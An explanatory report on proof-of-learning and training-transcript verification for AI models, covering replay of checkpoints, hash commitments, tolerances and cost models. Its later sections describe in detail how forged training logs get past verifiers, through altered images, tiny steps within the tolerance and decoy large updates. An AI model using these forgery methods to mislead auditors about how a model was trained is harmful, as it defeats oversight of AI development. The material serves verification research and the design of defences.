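# Proof-of-learning and training-transcript verification: checking claims about how an AI model was trained

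## What does it take to check a claim about how a model was trained?

Training-transcript verification means checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The account may cover the data, the settings, the amount of computation, or only the claim that this developer and nobody else did the work. Inspecting the finished model settles very little of this, because the model is a long list of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them which texts were used in training or how long the chips ran.

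Such a check involves a prover, who trained the model and makes claims about the training, and a verifier, who wants to know whether the claims are true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, mainly considers governments overseeing companies on their own territory and states overseeing one another under an agreement. Some governments already require developers to report on their models, but self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does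 not mention verification, but a company or state that slowed down under such an arrangement would want to know that its rivals had too.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training starts, software fills in the weights at random, usually from a distribution centred on zero. Training then repeats one operation many thousands of times. The software draws a batch of examples from the training data and measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, a quantity that engineers call the loss. For every weight it works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and each weight moves a short way against its own slope. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such step as

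$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ is the set of all weights before the step, $\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.500 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.480. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means that chance decides which examples land in which batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

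In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights. The model is far smaller than current ones, but the experiment gives an idea of the quantities involved. Each batch held 491,520 tokens (word fragments), and the run took 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one full pass through the training data. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

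Developers of large models already save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. If they also keep the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the random seeds, they have a training transcript. A seed is a short number from which a generator produces a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series, so recording it fixes both the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. For some optimizers, a checkpoint must include more than the weights. Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, keeps running averages of past gradients, and Shavit notes that a checkpoint must include these for anyone to resume training from it.

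In ordinary practice, a verifier who reruns the training from the complete transcript does not get exactly the same weights. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so when thousands of processors add up numbers in a slightly different order, the last digits change. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences carry forward and the weights from two runs of the same code diverge. Choi and colleagues treated this noise as irreducible.

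Even without noise, a full rerun would take as much computation as the original training. They point out that a government auditing every run this way would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The usual answer to both problems is to replay a single segment. The verifier starts from the segment's first checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint, so drift builds up over only one segment. The distance between the replayed checkpoint and the reported one is the reproduction error, and the verifier accepts the reported checkpoint if this error falls within a tolerance chosen to cover hardware noise. A dishonest developer can try to keep the discrepancies from cheating within that tolerance.

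### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Replay is useful only if the prover cannot change the record to suit the verifier's questions. The basic cryptographic tool for detecting such changes is the hash function, which turns an input of any size, from a sentence to a terabyte of weights, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. A verifier who holds the hash of a set of weights can therefore check whether the prover later presents those exact weights.

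A hash published in advance therefore commits the prover to particular data or weights without revealing them. If the content would be easy to guess, the prover mixes in a random number before hashing so that outsiders can't identify the content by hashing likely candidates. The timing of the commitment matters most. Jia and colleagues require hashes of the training data in the record because a prover could otherwise invent a series of checkpoints and then construct a dataset to fit them. Shavit goes further and suggests that the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know the final weights and so can't tailor a false record to them.

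A Merkle tree lets a prover commit to a whole dataset and later prove that one document was in it without producing the rest. If the dataset were hashed as one block, the prover would have to produce all of it. To build the tree, the prover hashes each document separately, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Publishing the root commits the prover to every document in the set. To show later that a particular document was included, the prover reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which is about 20 hashes for a million documents. Choi and colleagues suggest using such a tree so that the prover need reveal only the data the verifier asks to see.

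Signatures help verify who produced a record. The prover signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the prover encrypts its record so that only the verifier can open it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, so someone who copies the file cannot pretend to have published it first.

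A developer can hash, timestamp and sign a false account of its training as easily as a true one. These steps commit the developer to one account, but the verifier still has to check whether that account is true.

### When is a check good enough?

Cryptographers judge a proof system by its completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts true claims, and its soundness, meaning that it rejects false ones. Neither can be absolute when chips are noisy and the verifier looks at only part of the record. The definition of Choi and colleagues requires an honest transcript to pass with probability at least $1-\delta_1$, and a spoof, meaning a false transcript built to pass, to fail with probability at least $1-\delta_2$. Both deltas should be far below one half. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms for honest developers but makes forgery easier.

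The soundness of a check depends heavily on the size of the lie. Suppose the verifier replays three of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments, chosen at random, and that replay always exposes a false segment. The verifier catches the prover about 90 percent of the time if half the segments are made up, but only one time in six if a single segment is. A check that uses little compute will also almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in a handful of documents, as Choi and colleagues concede. They aim to catch lies that affect a substantial fraction of the data.

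Soundness also depends on how much computing time the forger has. Shavit defines a protocol as having hardness F if no forging method that runs in less than time F reliably gets past the verifier. Anyone who calls a protocol "secure" should be able to state F, and the right value depends on who is cheating.

Jia and colleagues also assume an honest verifier, and Choi and colleagues assume one that may see the data and the weights and will keep them secret. These assumptions are plausible for a court or a domestic regulator, but they are very demanding between rival states.

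### Four claims that a transcript may seem to support

A developer that presents a training transcript usually wants its audience to believe several claims, which need different evidence. Researchers treat checking these claims as separate problems. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verification of training data, verification of computing workloads and proof of learning under three different headings.

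*The logged computation took place.* This means that somebody ran the steps that lead from the first checkpoint to the last. Replaying those steps tests this directly. Proof-of-learning, a protocol by which a prover shows that it did the training behind a set of weights, aims to establish it. Replay is not enough by itself. Shavit mentions a crude trick in which the prover presents weights from the middle of a run as the random starting point. The verifier would have no record of the earlier steps to replay, so it also has to check the starting point.

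*It used the stated data and settings.* A developer can carry out a real run of the declared length and still misreport what went into it. It can add undeclared documents to the batches (data addition) or skip documents that the transcript lists (data subtraction). Choi and colleagues' examples of data that would matter to an auditor include texts on writing cyber-exploits, which a developer may want to hide, and data that make a model safer, which it may want to overstate. To support this claim, a protocol has to show that the transcript leads to the weights and that the prover could not find another dataset that would lead to the same weights.

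Even a sound transcript cannot establish that a developer trained nothing else, because it describes one run and the claim is about all the others. Shavit acknowledges that his own proposal for companies to publish hashed transcripts would not prove that they had no undisclosed models. Harack, Trager and colleagues make a more general point in *Verification for International AI Governance*: a state can give a credible account of what a given team has done, but it can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists. They see a partial remedy in the finite supply of AI chips, since the more chip time a prover accounts for, the less remains for hidden work. This evidence comes from counting chips and logging their use, so it depends on an accurate count.

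*The work served the stated purpose.* This is the hardest of the four claims to check, and arguably no verifier can check it in that form. Training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and, in Shavit's words, "at most differ in the code and data they use". Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about intent from their study because they hold that only observable actions and outcomes are verifiable. Replay can help check a rule about purpose only if the rule is restated in terms of something a transcript can contain. One of Shavit's examples shows what such a rule might look like: if a developer has trained a model to write code by reinforcement learning (training by reward) for more than X operations, the model must not score above Y on benchmark Z. Replay cannot establish whether a rule like that captures the purpose people cared about.

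### Who cheats, and what they can afford

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to guard against two kinds of cheating. In the first, a thief obtains another developer's finished model and claims to own it. The researchers assume that the thief knows the architecture, the weights and even the training data, but not the random draws made during training. In the second, a model owner spreads training over many rented machines and has to trust their operators, and a dishonest operator can collect the fee and return made-up weights.

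Both are trying to save money. A thief who had to spend as much on a false history as on real training could have trained a model of its own, and a worker in that position could have done the job. Jia and colleagues accordingly count a forgery as a successful spoof only if it costs less than the training it imitates, and they ask of a good protocol that the expected cost of any attack be at least the cost of honest training. (A saboteur among the workers, whom they also consider, need not care about cost. A wrong update is still a wrong update, and replay can find it.)

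A developer that did train the model, but lies about how, has already paid for the training and holds the true transcript with every checkpoint and seed. The secrecy that protects an owner against a thief therefore offers no protection here. The developer wants a second, cleaner history that ends at the same weights. It could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one stopped, to hide how much computation it used. Shavit expects that such a developer might pay double the cost of training to break a rule unnoticed, so a guarantee that forgery costs as much as training would do little to deter it. Choi and colleagues ask for protection against every computationally feasible attack, however much computation it needs relative to the original run. A protocol that achieved this would also stop the thief and the idle worker, but success against thieves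 is only weak evidence that a protocol would work against regulated companies or rival states.

If anything restrains this developer, it is the risk of exposure. Choi and colleagues and Shavit both model it as a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat, but only if it expects to go unnoticed. They take the term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Assuming this kind of adversary makes the verifier's task easier, because a check that misses some forgeries can still deter cheating. If a developer gains 10 units from a successful lie and loses 90 when exposed, a one-in-ten chance of detection reduces its expected gain to zero. Shavit adds that the prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can keep some tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods.

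For a state that thinks a lead in AI is decisive, though, the gain from lying may be 90 and the penalty 10, so the verifier would have to catch nine lies in ten. A prover may also stop caring about appearances and refuse inspection. Shavit would treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but the verifier would then have no transcript to examine.

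## How does proof-of-learning check a training run?

Proof-of-learning takes its name from proof-of-work, the scheme by which Bitcoin miners show that they have spent computing time. A miner looks for a number that produces a hash with enough leading zeros. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check the winning number by computing a single hash. Jia and colleagues wanted training to produce similar evidence. Gradient descent has no comparable shortcut for checking, so their verifier confirms a training step by computing it again. The protocol is essentially a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat any step, plus a rule for choosing which steps to repeat. The prover has to keep records but can use the same model and training method as before.

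### What the prover records

The paper writes a proof as four ordered lists, $(\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$:

- $\mathbb{W}$ holds the checkpoints.
- $\mathbb{I}$ holds the index numbers of the training examples in each batch, so that a verifier with the dataset can rebuild the batch exactly.
- $\mathbb{H}$ holds a hash of each batch's data. The paper calls these hashes signatures, although they involve no private key.
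- $\mathbb{A}$ holds whatever else goes into a step: the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer, and settings such as the learning rate, which may change during the run.

The training software adds to the last three lists at every step. It saves the weights only every $k$ steps because they take up far more space, so each segment is $k$ steps long. The prover encrypts, signs and timestamps the four lists only when training ends, so the timestamp can't show that the prover chose its data before training.

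A developer may not want to hand over its data unless there is a dispute. Jia and colleagues allow for this with what they call lazy verification. The prover publishes the hashes and keeps the dataset. If someone later challenges the model, the prover reveals the batches for the segments under test, and the verifier checks them against the published hashes.

This protects the data less than one might hope. The software reshuffles the examples in every epoch, so each epoch's check exposes a fresh random sample. If the verifier replays $Q$ segments per epoch in a run of $E$ epochs with $S$ steps each, the expected share of the dataset that it sees is

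$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

In the team's experiments, a run had 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Replaying one step per epoch would expose about 40 percent of the data, and replaying one 12-step segment per epoch would expose nearly all of it. The problem is milder for a model that sees its data only once. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, replaying three of the 18 segments would expose a sixth of the training data.

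### Where did the run begin?

The verifier starts with the first checkpoint. If the prover claims a random start, the verifier must check that the weights don't come from the middle of a run. Developers draw initial weights from a handful of well-known distributions, and the protocol accepts only initialization methods from a public list, so a forger can't invent a distribution to fit weights it already has.

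The verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether a set of numbers could have come from a given distribution. At each weight's value in a layer, the verifier compares the share of the layer's weights below that value with the share expected under the claimed distribution. It then converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability that weights drawn at random from that distribution would show a gap at least that large. If any layer's p-value is below 0.01, the verifier rejects the proof.

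The test is very sensitive. Jia and colleagues tried it on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the deeper ResNet-50. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. A prover could hide a few steps this way but couldn't hide half of a training run.

However, the check may reject too many honest provers. ResNet-20 has 20 layers of weights. If each properly drawn layer has a one percent chance of failing, about 18 percent of honest initializations will fail in at least one layer. A verifier would need a stricter threshold for rejecting a layer to account for the number of layers, but the paper recommends such a correction only where the layers are not initialized independently.

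Many developers begin from an existing model instead of random weights. A thief could exploit this by training a stolen model for a few more steps, logging those steps honestly, and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky initialization. The protocol therefore requires a proof that starts from an earlier model to come with a previously published proof for that model. The earlier proof may itself rest on another, forming a chain of trust that goes back to a random start. The verifier keeps a record of the proofs it has accepted, so it can usually just look up the earlier ones.

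Acceptance probabilities multiply along the chain. If an honest proof passes 95 percent of the time, a chain of five such proofs passes only 77 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the scheme for very long chains and leave the problem to later work.

### Replaying a segment

For each segment under test, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, $W_t$, and checks the batches against their hashes. It then runs $k$ updates with the logged data and settings. Each update follows the rule for gradient descent, with an extra term $z_t$ for the noise that hardware and software add:

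$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

The verifier ends up with its own version of the next checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A common choice for $d$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. One segment over the tolerance is enough to reject the whole proof.

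For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss on an example $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$, so the slope is $w - x$. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The first example is 10, so the slope is −10 and the weight moves to 1. The second example is 4, so the slope is −3 and the weight moves to 1.3. The log contains the checkpoints 0, 1 and 1.3, the data 10 and 4, and the learning rate.

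To replay the second step, the verifier starts from 1, trains on 4 and gets 1.3, as the prover reported. If the prover had falsely logged the second example as 5, the replay would have given 1.4, and the verifier would have caught the false entry with any tolerance below 0.1.

But a single step from 0 on the example 13 also ends at 1.3. A prover could hand over that shorter log, and it would replay perfectly. Neither the final weight nor a successful replay identifies the data used in training. The replay shows only that the logged data lead to the logged weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, a 2023 paper that uses the same protocol, defines a log as valid if every logged update lands within the tolerance of the next logged weights, and both logs meet that definition.

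The ambiguity matters for other claims about data too. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) builds on such logs to argue that "unlearning", the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, is not always well-defined. Coincidences like the 13 are much harder to find in a real network, because one batch would have to account for all the weights at once, but the replay itself doesn't rule them out. The early commitment that Shavit suggests would stop the prover from switching logs afterwards, and Choi and colleagues later added random seeds that depend on the data.

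### How much error should the verifier tolerate?

Jia and colleagues measured the noise on small models. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in 10 classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each set contains 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Training for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images took 78,000 steps.

To get a reference distance, Jia and colleagues trained pairs of models independently, with different initial weights and different shuffling, and measured the distance between their final weights. The table gives the reproduction error as a fraction of this reference distance, using their Euclidean figures. A value near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the reported weights as an independently trained model would.

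| What the verifier replays | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The whole-run replays used the same initial weights, batches and settings as the original run, but still ended up almost as far from the original model as a model from an unrelated run. The researchers explain this using a result about entropy, a measure of how many different paths a run could take. If the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution, entropy grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

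Deterministic operations are software routines that avoid some sources of randomness. They cut the error for ResNet-20 by about 40 percent, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50, probably because its noise came mainly from another source. Frequent checkpoints worked better. For ResNet-20, even one checkpoint per epoch gave a smaller error than deterministic operations did over the whole run.

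The tolerance has to lie above the largest honest error and well below the reference distance. That range is wide, and the team's own publications give different values. The paper suggests the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb, or a range fixed by law. A blog post about the paper, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), puts the tolerance two orders of magnitude below the distance between independently trained models. The code that Jia and colleagues released has a much looser default, a Euclidean distance of 10. The reference distance for ResNet-20 is about 71, so a replay may be off by 14 percent of the distance to an unrelated model. The default segment length of 100 steps explains some of this looseness. Anyone who reports that a proof "passed" should also report the tolerance and the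 segment length, because the result means little without them.

### Which segments to replay

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier measures the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, ranks these distances within each epoch, and replays the training between the pairs with the $Q$ largest. The ranking requires no training, but the verifier needs every checkpoint to do it.

The reasoning is that honest updates tend to be small, since large ones overshoot, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces has to make a large jump somewhere. The researchers tested this on a forgery by concatenation, in which the thief trains a fresh model for a while for an honest beginning, trains the stolen model for one more epoch for an honest ending, and joins the two logs. Every step is genuine except the one from the fresh model to the stolen one. In their tests, this jump was about as large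 as the reference distance and far larger than any real update, so replaying the single largest update in each epoch would have exposed it.

Random checks would almost certainly have missed it. If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability $1-f$, and $q$ independent choices catch the forgery with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^q$$

The formula also applies outside AI. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) uses it to check whether a storage company has corrupted part of a customer's file. For a training run, a 90 percent chance of detection takes 22 checks if a tenth of the run is false and 230 if one percent is. The number of checks depends on the fraction that is false and hardly at all on the length of the run.

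The formula is slightly pessimistic, because a sensible verifier never picks the same segment twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the exact version for a related problem, tampering with compressed model files. If $m$ of $N$ units are false, $q$ distinct checks find at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{q} \Big/ \binom{N}{q}$$

When only one unit is false, the chance of detection reduces to $q/N$, so a 90 percent chance requires checking 90 percent of the units. The concatenated log has one false step among roughly 78,000, so a verifier would have to replay about 70,000 steps. Replaying 200 random steps, the same number as under the largest-update rule, would find the jump about once in 390 attempts.

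A forger can exploit a verifier that checks only the largest updates, because the forger controls how large its updates are. If it knows $Q$, it can raise the learning rate to take that many genuine but very large steps in each epoch, and the verifier then uses all its checks on these decoys. Jia and colleagues noticed this and suggested a larger $Q$, some additional random checks, or regular tests of the model's accuracy, which such steps would probably damage. The forger can't plan around random checks if it can't predict which updates will be drawn. But random checks rarely find a single break, so a verifier would want to check both the largest updates and a random sample.

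Random checks also rely on replay exposing every false segment they select, and replay can miss one. *SciCheck* (2026), a more recent framework based on random spot checks, calculates that checking 29 segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching a run with a tenth of its segments fabricated. Recomputing that many segments took between one and four seconds for its small models. In its tests, the forger stopped training at some point and repeated the same checkpoint from then on. One forged run passed even though the verifier had checked the segment in which training stopped. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were real, so the error was 0.58 of the distance the weights should have moved, which was within the tolerance of 0.65.

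### What the checks cost

The prover must store $\frac{ES}{k}|W|$, where $|W|$ is the size of one set of weights. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly one megabyte at four bytes each. Saving one checkpoint per epoch takes about 0.2 gigabytes for the full run, and saving one per step takes 84 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues halve this by saving the weights at lower precision, which they found adds very little error.

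The formula leaves out the optimizer state (information carried over from earlier steps), which the released code saves. The CIFAR runs in that code use momentum, a running combination of past gradients that adds one number per weight, so they need about twice the storage the formula gives. *OVIG* (2026), a newer replay protocol, explicitly includes the optimizer state in each committed checkpoint. A prover that keeps its dataset private must also store a copy for as long as a challenge is possible.

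Verification takes $O(E \cdot Q \cdot k \cdot C_{|W|})$ computation, where $C_{|W|}$ is the computation needed for one update to a model of that size. The full training run takes $E \cdot S \cdot C_{|W|}$, so the verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of it. The code's default settings check two segments of 100 steps per epoch, which is about half the training run in the experiments described above.

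No choice of $k$ keeps both storage and verification work low, because the number of checkpoints per epoch multiplied by the share of training repeated equals $Q$. The paper recommends one checkpoint per epoch as a low-storage option, since developers often save that many anyway and the reproduction error stays tolerable. But each epoch is then a single segment, so replaying one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the verifier would repeat only a tenth of the training, but the prover would store ten times as much.

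### Why forgery should cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues argue that a thief who lacks the checkpoints can realistically construct a training history only by working backwards from the final weights or forwards from a new start.

Working backwards means undoing gradient descent. For each step, the thief knows $W_t$ and has to find a $W_{t-1}$ that satisfies

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

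Undoing a step is easy in the one-weight example. The step on 4 ended at 1.3, so the weight before it was $(1.3 - 0.4)/0.9 = 1$. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the unknown earlier weights through many nonlinear layers, and nobody knows a formula for recovering them. The thief has to guess the weights, test the guess and improve it. Each test requires at least one gradient computation, which is the main work of a training step, so undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing one.

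In practice, inverting LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training it. Taking fewer, larger steps backwards would save the thief work, but the reproduction error rose quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. Inverting 50 steps of the two ResNets gave errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for single steps of honest training. Only a verifier with a tight tolerance could use this gap to detect inversion. For ResNet-20, an error of 0.048 is a Euclidean distance of about 3.4, which would pass under the code's default tolerance of 10.

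The thief must also arrive at weights that look randomly initialized. When the researchers trained models for 50 steps and then inverted all 50, the resulting weights failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a huge margin.

Working forwards, the thief can train a new model and steer it towards the stolen weights, for example by adding a penalty to the loss for distance from them. The verifier would see this penalty in the logged settings, and it would contain the final weights before training had supposedly reached them. The thief could try to hide the steering in the training data instead. Ordinary gradient methods can't do this because the penalty doesn't depend on the data, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the data. Searching without gradients took far more computation than training.

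The paper presents its claim about inversion as a conjecture. The claim covers numerical root-finding on the same model, so it does not rule out forging a log that passes verification without recovering a real training history. The rest of the argument consists of attacks that the researchers tried without success. The argument also does not apply to a developer that already has every checkpoint.

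In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers name three assumptions the protocol makes. First, honest training steps must be reproducible within a small error. Second, the segments the verifier checks must be representative, so that if any segment is false, at least one of the checked segments is too. Third, no method that starts from the final weights may produce a passing log with fewer resources than honest training. Proving the third assumption would require knowing whether the end point of training determines the path that led there, which the researchers describe as an open problem in learning theory. They also report forgeries that take fewer resources than training, which contradict the experimental case for the protocol's security.

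## Why can a proof of learning be forged?

The experimental evidence for proof-of-learning was that the attacks Jia and colleagues tried had failed. Later the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported attacks that succeeded. In these attacks, the forger has a stolen model and some training images, and falsely claims to have trained the model from a random start. The forged log passed the replay check and took less time to produce than honest training.

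The title refers to inputs altered slightly, usually in ways people can't see, to make a model give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues altered training images in a similar way to control how a batch would change the weights. They first tried to cover most of the distance to the stolen weights in a single step, but this failed. For ResNet-20, the reproduction error was 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.033 for a genuine log that took about as long to produce.

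The versions of the attack that worked exploited the verifier's tolerance. The forged checkpoints moved towards the stolen weights in segments shorter than the tolerance, so the altered images only had to keep the replay from moving the weights much.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR set-ups from the original paper and on a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The table gives the range of log lengths for which the forgery passed and took less time than honest training. Shorter logs had errors too large to pass, and forging longer ones took more time than honest training.

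| Model and data | Honest steps | Forged steps, batches altered one by one | Forged steps, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, part of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Within these ranges, the forged logs had smaller reproduction errors than the honest ones, so a verifier could not reject them without also rejecting honest provers. They also took less storage. The accuracy of their intermediate models rose much as it does in real training, which weakens the accuracy checks that Jia and colleagues suggested.

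How much computation a forger saves is less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a forged step takes 31 gradient computations when the forger alters batches one by one. A 1,000-step forgery would then need 31,000, compared with 78,000 for honest training. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and got a much higher figure, which would mean the same forgery takes nearly twice as much computation as honest training. But in Zhang and colleagues' own timings, forging was faster than honest training, even when the forger used the slowest of four graphics processors (GPUs) and the honest prover used the fastest.

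A verifier that knows the true dataset in advance can defeat this attack by checking the images against it. A verifier that doesn't might look for altered copies of the owner's images, but the forgery also worked when the forger and the owner used separate halves of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks as training converges, though they concede that a forger could then take smaller steps. They also suggest a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which would be secure but, in their view, would take far too much computation.

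Fang and colleagues found a simpler defence. Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both values ten times smaller, the attack failed. The verifier should choose these values anyway, so the forger can't insist on ones that make the attack easier.

### Why the tolerance leaves room for a forger

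Shortening the segments did not make the protocol secure, because Fang and colleagues then found a forgery that takes less computation and works at any segment length. In their analysis, the verifier has to check that the logged updates are valid and establish precedence, meaning that the person presenting the log trained the model first. Their practical attacks defeat the validity check.

The forgery that takes less computation makes the same false claim as before, but without altered images or the real training data. The forger keeps consecutive checkpoints close together and logs settings under which training barely changes the weights. Forging each segment takes less computation than running the model once on a batch, while honestly training a 100-step segment takes as much as about 300 such runs. The forgery passed even when the verifier replayed every segment with a tolerance of 0.008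 times the reference distance.

Jia and colleagues' code has a default tolerance of 10 for the distance between the replayed weights and the reported checkpoint. Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by 30 and the replay ends 1 away from the checkpoint, so the segment correctly passes. Now suppose a forged segment moves the weights by 2 in a direction the forger chooses, while the replay hardly moves them. The end points are about 2 apart, so this segment also passes, although the logged training explains almost none of the reported movement. About 36 such segments would cover a distance of 71, the typical gap between two independently trained ResNet-20 models.

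A fixed tolerance doesn't account for how far the weights were supposed to move. A verifier that lowers it enough to catch tiny forged steps may also reject noisier honest steps. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the error to be smaller than both the reported movement and the replayed movement. In the example, the honest segment still passes easily, but the forged one fails because its replayed movement is close to zero.

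This rule rejected both their own forgery and that of Zhang and colleagues. Honest developers sometimes take very small steps too, and the rule accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in all five runs. A relative tolerance can still be too loose. SciCheck used one and accepted the partly fabricated segment described earlier.

Fang and colleagues also attacked the rule for choosing which segments to replay. Jia and colleagues had foreseen that a forger could use genuine but very large updates as decoys. Fang and colleagues built a log with such decoys for a verifier that replays the five largest updates in each epoch, and the verifier chose the decoys every time. The forger has to do real training only where it expects a check, so forging the log takes little more computation than verifying it. The extra and random checks that Jia and colleagues suggested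 would help against this attack, since most of the log is false.

### What a formal guarantee would require

Fang and colleagues prove that, for any required rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. They also prove that, under an assumption about how forged steps are distributed, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the rate of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If this largest tolerance is below the smallest one, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proofs don't give a verifier a way to calculate either value. Both depend on noise that varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and nobody has a precise model of that noise.

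Precedence raises a different problem. Even if every logged step were valid, a thief might find a genuine training path to the stolen weights using less computation than the original training. A deep network's loss has many low points and many routes to each of them. If it had a single lowest point, like a bowl, everyone who trained for long enough would arrive at the same weights. Nobody knows whether knowing one low point makes it possible to find a route there that takes less computation, so nobody can yet prove that forgery must take as much computation as training.

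Fang and colleagues tried and failed to find a training path from a newly initialized model to the stolen weights. When they tried reordering the real training data, no image moved the model closer to those weights. Made-up training data did no better, because reducing the training loss tended to increase the distance to the target. Manipulating the optimizer brought the weights closer, but a large gap remained after as much computation as honest training takes. These experiments suggest that finding such a path is hard for a thief, but they can't rule out a better method.

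In practice, the timestamp in the original protocol is a simpler way to show who had the model first, because a thief who steals the model after the owner publishes its log will have a later timestamp. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping the timestamp and the hashes of the training data, so that a forger can't wait to invent data until after learning which segments the verifier will replay.

### Testing the data behind a log

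Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, tried to find a test that would catch whole classes of forgery, because researchers kept proposing checks that others soon broke. ("Proof-of-training" is another name for proof-of-learning.) They also broke the approach used by some newer schemes, which look only at statistical features of the checkpoints and never replay the training.

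They assume a strong thief who knows the training data, the settings and even the random seed, but wants to spend less than the honest owner did. They argue that such a thief can save money in two ways. The thief can use the stolen weights to steer the training, or submit a series of checkpoints without suitable data to account for it. Jia and colleagues expected the verifier to notice steering in the logged settings. Chang and colleagues are less optimistic, since a prover may submit its training code as a program that is hard to inspect.

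The test relies on the fact that, in real training, the path of the weights depends on the examples. A steered path ends at the stolen model almost regardless of the examples, so it contains less information about them. The verifier constructs artificial data that would move the weights along the logged path, trains several new models on those data, and measures their accuracy on real test examples. If the log is honest, the artificial data should resemble the real training data, and the new models should be accurate.

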